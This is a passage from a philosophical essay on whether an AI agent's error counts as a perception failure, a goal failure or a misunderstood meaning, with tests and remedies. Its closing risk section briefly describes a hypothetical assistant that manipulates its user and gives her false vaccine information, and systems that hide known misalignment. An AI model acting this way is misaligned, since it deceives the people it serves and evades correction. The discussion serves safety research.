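An engineer can also look inside the agent, but this requires knowing what its internal states mean. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Reading the procedure in her head could show which is true, but only if its variables mean what they appear to mean. The same problem arises with a probe that finds a "red key" signal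 when the robot looks at the ball. The signal could be a mistaken detection of a key or a correct detection of something red.

### The wrong meaning for the words

On the third view, the robot's sight and pursuit are both intact:

1. The agent registers the ball as red and as a ball.
2. For each phrase, it competently goes to an object that fits the meaning it has learned.
3. The meaning it has learned for "the red key" is "a red thing".

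The fault is therefore in the link between the words and the object. Tyler Burge describes a similar human error in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). A patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, not knowing that arthritis affects only joints. He feels the pain and wants treatment, but he is wrong about what "arthritis" covers. Burge argues that the patient's thoughts were still about arthritis, because their content depends partly on how his community uses the word.

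A misunderstanding can look like a strange desire. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes everyone knows about bike lanes might conclude the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

One experiment used simulated walkers in mazes, some of whom didn't know that they could walk through certain openings. In two of three mazes, these walkers couldn't reach their preferred goal without using an opening, so they went to the other goal. A program that inferred only what the walkers wanted wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that they preferred the goal they visited more often. A program that also inferred what the walkers understood got the preference right. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same paths were much closer to those of the second program.

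In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. But for a robot whose goal comes entirely from the instruction, it isn't obvious that concepts and goals are separate. If "the red key" sends the robot to anything red, we could just as well say that the phrase gives it the goal of reaching red things.

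In "Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes" (1956), Quine distinguishes wanting a particular sloop from just wanting to have one. Similarly, a robot may pursue whatever the words name, or it may pursue a particular kind of thing that the words have come to trigger. If it follows forty other phrases correctly, the first description is better, because one wrong meaning explains the error and we don't need a separate goal for every phrase. If the robot has learned only one instruction, there is little basis for distinguishing the two.

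### What a state that responds to keys and balls means

The third premise also assumes that the robot's internal state means "a red thing". It might instead mean "red key", and the robot might be misapplying it to the ball. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what determines the meaning of a state like this.

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor discusses the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a mental state means whatever causes it, and horses on dark nights sometimes cause the state that cows usually cause. The state would then mean "cow or horse on a dark night", so it would never be wrong. By the same reasoning, a state that responds to red keys and red balls would mean "red key or red ball", and the robot couldn't misrepresent either object.

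Fodor's solution is *asymmetric dependence*. Horses cause the state only because cows do, but cows would still cause it if horses didn't. The state therefore means "cow". This gives different answers for two robots:

- In the first, poor light makes a ball look like a key. The ball triggers the state only because keys do, so the state means "key" and the robot has made a mistake.
- In the second, anything red triggers the state. The response to balls doesn't depend on the response to keys, so the state means "a red thing" and represents the ball correctly.

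Fred Dretske proposed in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that learning fixes what an internal state means. While a teacher corrects the learner, the state comes to carry the information that something is a key. If a ball later triggers the state, that is an error. Fodor objected that no clear moment marks the end of learning, though this is less of a problem for a robot whose network stops changing on a known date. Fodor also pointed out that the wrong object might have triggered the state during learning if it had been there. This second objection applies to the red-key rooms, where no red ball was ever present to prompt a correction.

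In "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan argues that a state means whatever has to be true for the part of the system that uses it to succeed as it has in the past. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, but this has helped frogs only when the thing was food. The frog's signal therefore means "food", and is wrong when the thing is a pellet. In training, going to the red object earned the robot a reward because the object was the red key. On this account, the robot's state means "red key", so the robot misrepresents the ball even if it detects every colour and shape correctly.

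In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske acknowledged a difficulty that also affects this application of Millikan's account. Some bacteria have internal magnets that guide them down to the low-oxygen water they need. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into water that kills them. The internal magnet may then be misrepresenting where the safe water is, or it may be correctly representing the direction of the magnetic field. Redness was a similar guide for the robot, since following it worked only because the red object was always the key.

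Fodor's account therefore favours saying that the robot that responds to anything red has a word's meaning wrong, while Millikan's favours saying that it misrepresents the object. The two accounts can differ even given all the same facts about the robot's network, training and behaviour.

### No single answer

That disagreement supports the fourth view, which also has three premises:

1. The label depends on where an observer draws the line between the agent's goal and the abilities it uses to reach it.
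2. More than one line is reasonable.
3. No further fact about the agent favours one of them.

Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question. But one could also say that it mistook 6 for an unknown, or that it misunderstood the instruction to answer once it had all the values.

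Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) supports the third premise. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine argues that each translation can fit everything the speaker would ever say if the linguist adjusts the translation of other words.

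Quine's kind of uncertainty doesn't transfer well to the robot. A gripper that lifts a key also lifts the key's parts, so the uncertainty makes no difference to an engineer. But "red key" and "red thing" no longer pick out the same objects once a red ball enters the room. An agent that misperceives the key would also respond differently to better light or a correction than an agent with the wrong goal. The third premise is therefore false for many agents.

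For some agents, there may be no correct choice between "perception failure" and "goal failure". If an agent sees red as blue and has also swapped the words "red" and "blue", the two errors always cancel, and we could just as well call them an unusual internal code. The choice is also unclear for the policy described earlier, which only adds up the separate influences of colour, shape and place, because nothing in the network determines which label is correct.

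### Four test cases

The first three views lead to different predictions about what a robot will do beyond a single trip to the ball. The table applies to a robot that can answer questions and use corrections.

| What the robot does | Misperceives the ball | Has the wrong goal | Has learned the wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the ball's colour and shape correctly, then goes to it | unlikely | expected | expected |
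| Turns away from the ball after a closer look | expected | unlikely | unlikely |
| Makes the same error with every verb, including "avoid" | expected | unlikely | expected |
| Goes to the ball again after the user explains the mistake | unlikely | expected | unlikely |

**Naming the colour.** If the robot goes to the red ball and says that it is red, it hasn't misperceived the colour. The tester also has to ask what kind of object it is, because the key is red too. If the robot answers "a ball", the tester can ask it to point to the red key. If it points to the ball, it has probably learned the wrong meaning. If it points to the key and then goes to the ball, that suggests a wrong goal or a habit. These answers are weaker evidence if different parts of the robot produce its answers and its movements, because the information in the answer may never reach the arm, just as a written subtask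 may not steer it.

If a robot told to reach the red key approaches a red ball and turns away after a closer look, that is evidence that it mistook the ball for the key. A robot whose goal is the ball has no reason to leave when it sees the ball more clearly. Suppose a robot that mistook the ball for the key turns away 80% of the time, and one whose goal is the ball does so 10% of the time for other reasons. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, one turn makes misperception 89% likely. The tester should also ask for the red ball and check that the robot reaches it, because a robot that turns away then too may just have trouble moving at close range.

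If the robot picks up, pushes and points to the ball whenever the user mentions the red key, the error lies in how it handles the phrase or the object, not in one routine. The tester can learn more by telling it to "avoid the red key". A robot with a goal of reaching the ball would still go to it, while one that misperceives the ball or has learned the wrong meaning for the phrase would stay away from it. The tester first needs to confirm that the robot understands "avoid", because some agents ignore words such as "not". If the robot does stay away from the ball, replacing the phrase with a picture of a red key could then distinguish misperception from a wrongly learned meaning.

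Persisting after a correction seems to be the clearest sign of a wrong goal, but that depends on the correction. If the user says only "wrong", a robot that still sees the ball as a key has no reason to choose differently. A better correction is "That's a ball, and I want the key beside it." Someone who has misunderstood a word can be expected to accept such an explanation, as Burge's patient accepts his doctor's. A robot that never learned to use corrections will persist whatever the cause of its mistake, so its persistence isn't evidence of a wrong goal. The evidence for a wrong goal is stronger if the robot accepts similar corrections about other objects.

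### Whether the label matters for remedy

The label suggests what to try first. If perception failed, an engineer might try a better camera or new examples of the phrase. If the goal is wrong, they might look for whatever in training led the agent to pursue the ball. Using the wrong label can have serious consequences. Rane and colleagues prove that a program that learns by watching people can perform much worse if it ignores their misunderstandings. The possible loss grows with the size of the misunderstanding and with how much weight the program gives to future rewards.

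Arguably, though, the label often doesn't matter. Many of these errors arise because training never separated the red key from other red things, and adding red balls and blue keys to the training levels can help whichever label is correct. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, in which the agent ran past a misplaced coin. They found that placing the coin at random in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. They did not first have to decide whether the original agent had failed to recognise the coin or was not pursuing it.

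Shah and colleagues also suggest training several networks that all fit the training data, and asking a person when the networks disagree. In the test room, a network that follows colour and one that follows shape might choose different objects, so the robot could ask which one the user meant. This also works without a label, although a robot that requires every network to agree may ask too often. It may not ask at all if every network has learned the same wrong rule.

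### Whether the label matters for risk

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal failures may be more dangerous than capability failures, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. For example, Shah and colleagues' sphere agent did worse than random when it followed a misleading partner.

A robot that misperceives an object can still be very competent. If it mistakes a bottle of bleach for a bottle of water and carries it smoothly to a child, the danger is the same as if its goal were to deliver bleach. The risk from one trip depends on what the robot picks up and how reliably it delivers it.

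Whether an error is labelled a perception failure or a goal failure matters more for what happens afterwards. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant knows she prefers this, but it tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant and gives her false information about vaccines. If it had only been mistaken about her preference, her request would have corrected it.

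Some researchers expect the worst goal failures to come from systems that know their behaviour isn't what people intended and actively hide this. A robot going to the red ball instead of the red key is very weak evidence of such deception. It can follow the colour rule without representing what the user wanted at all, in which case it doesn't know of any mismatch to hide.
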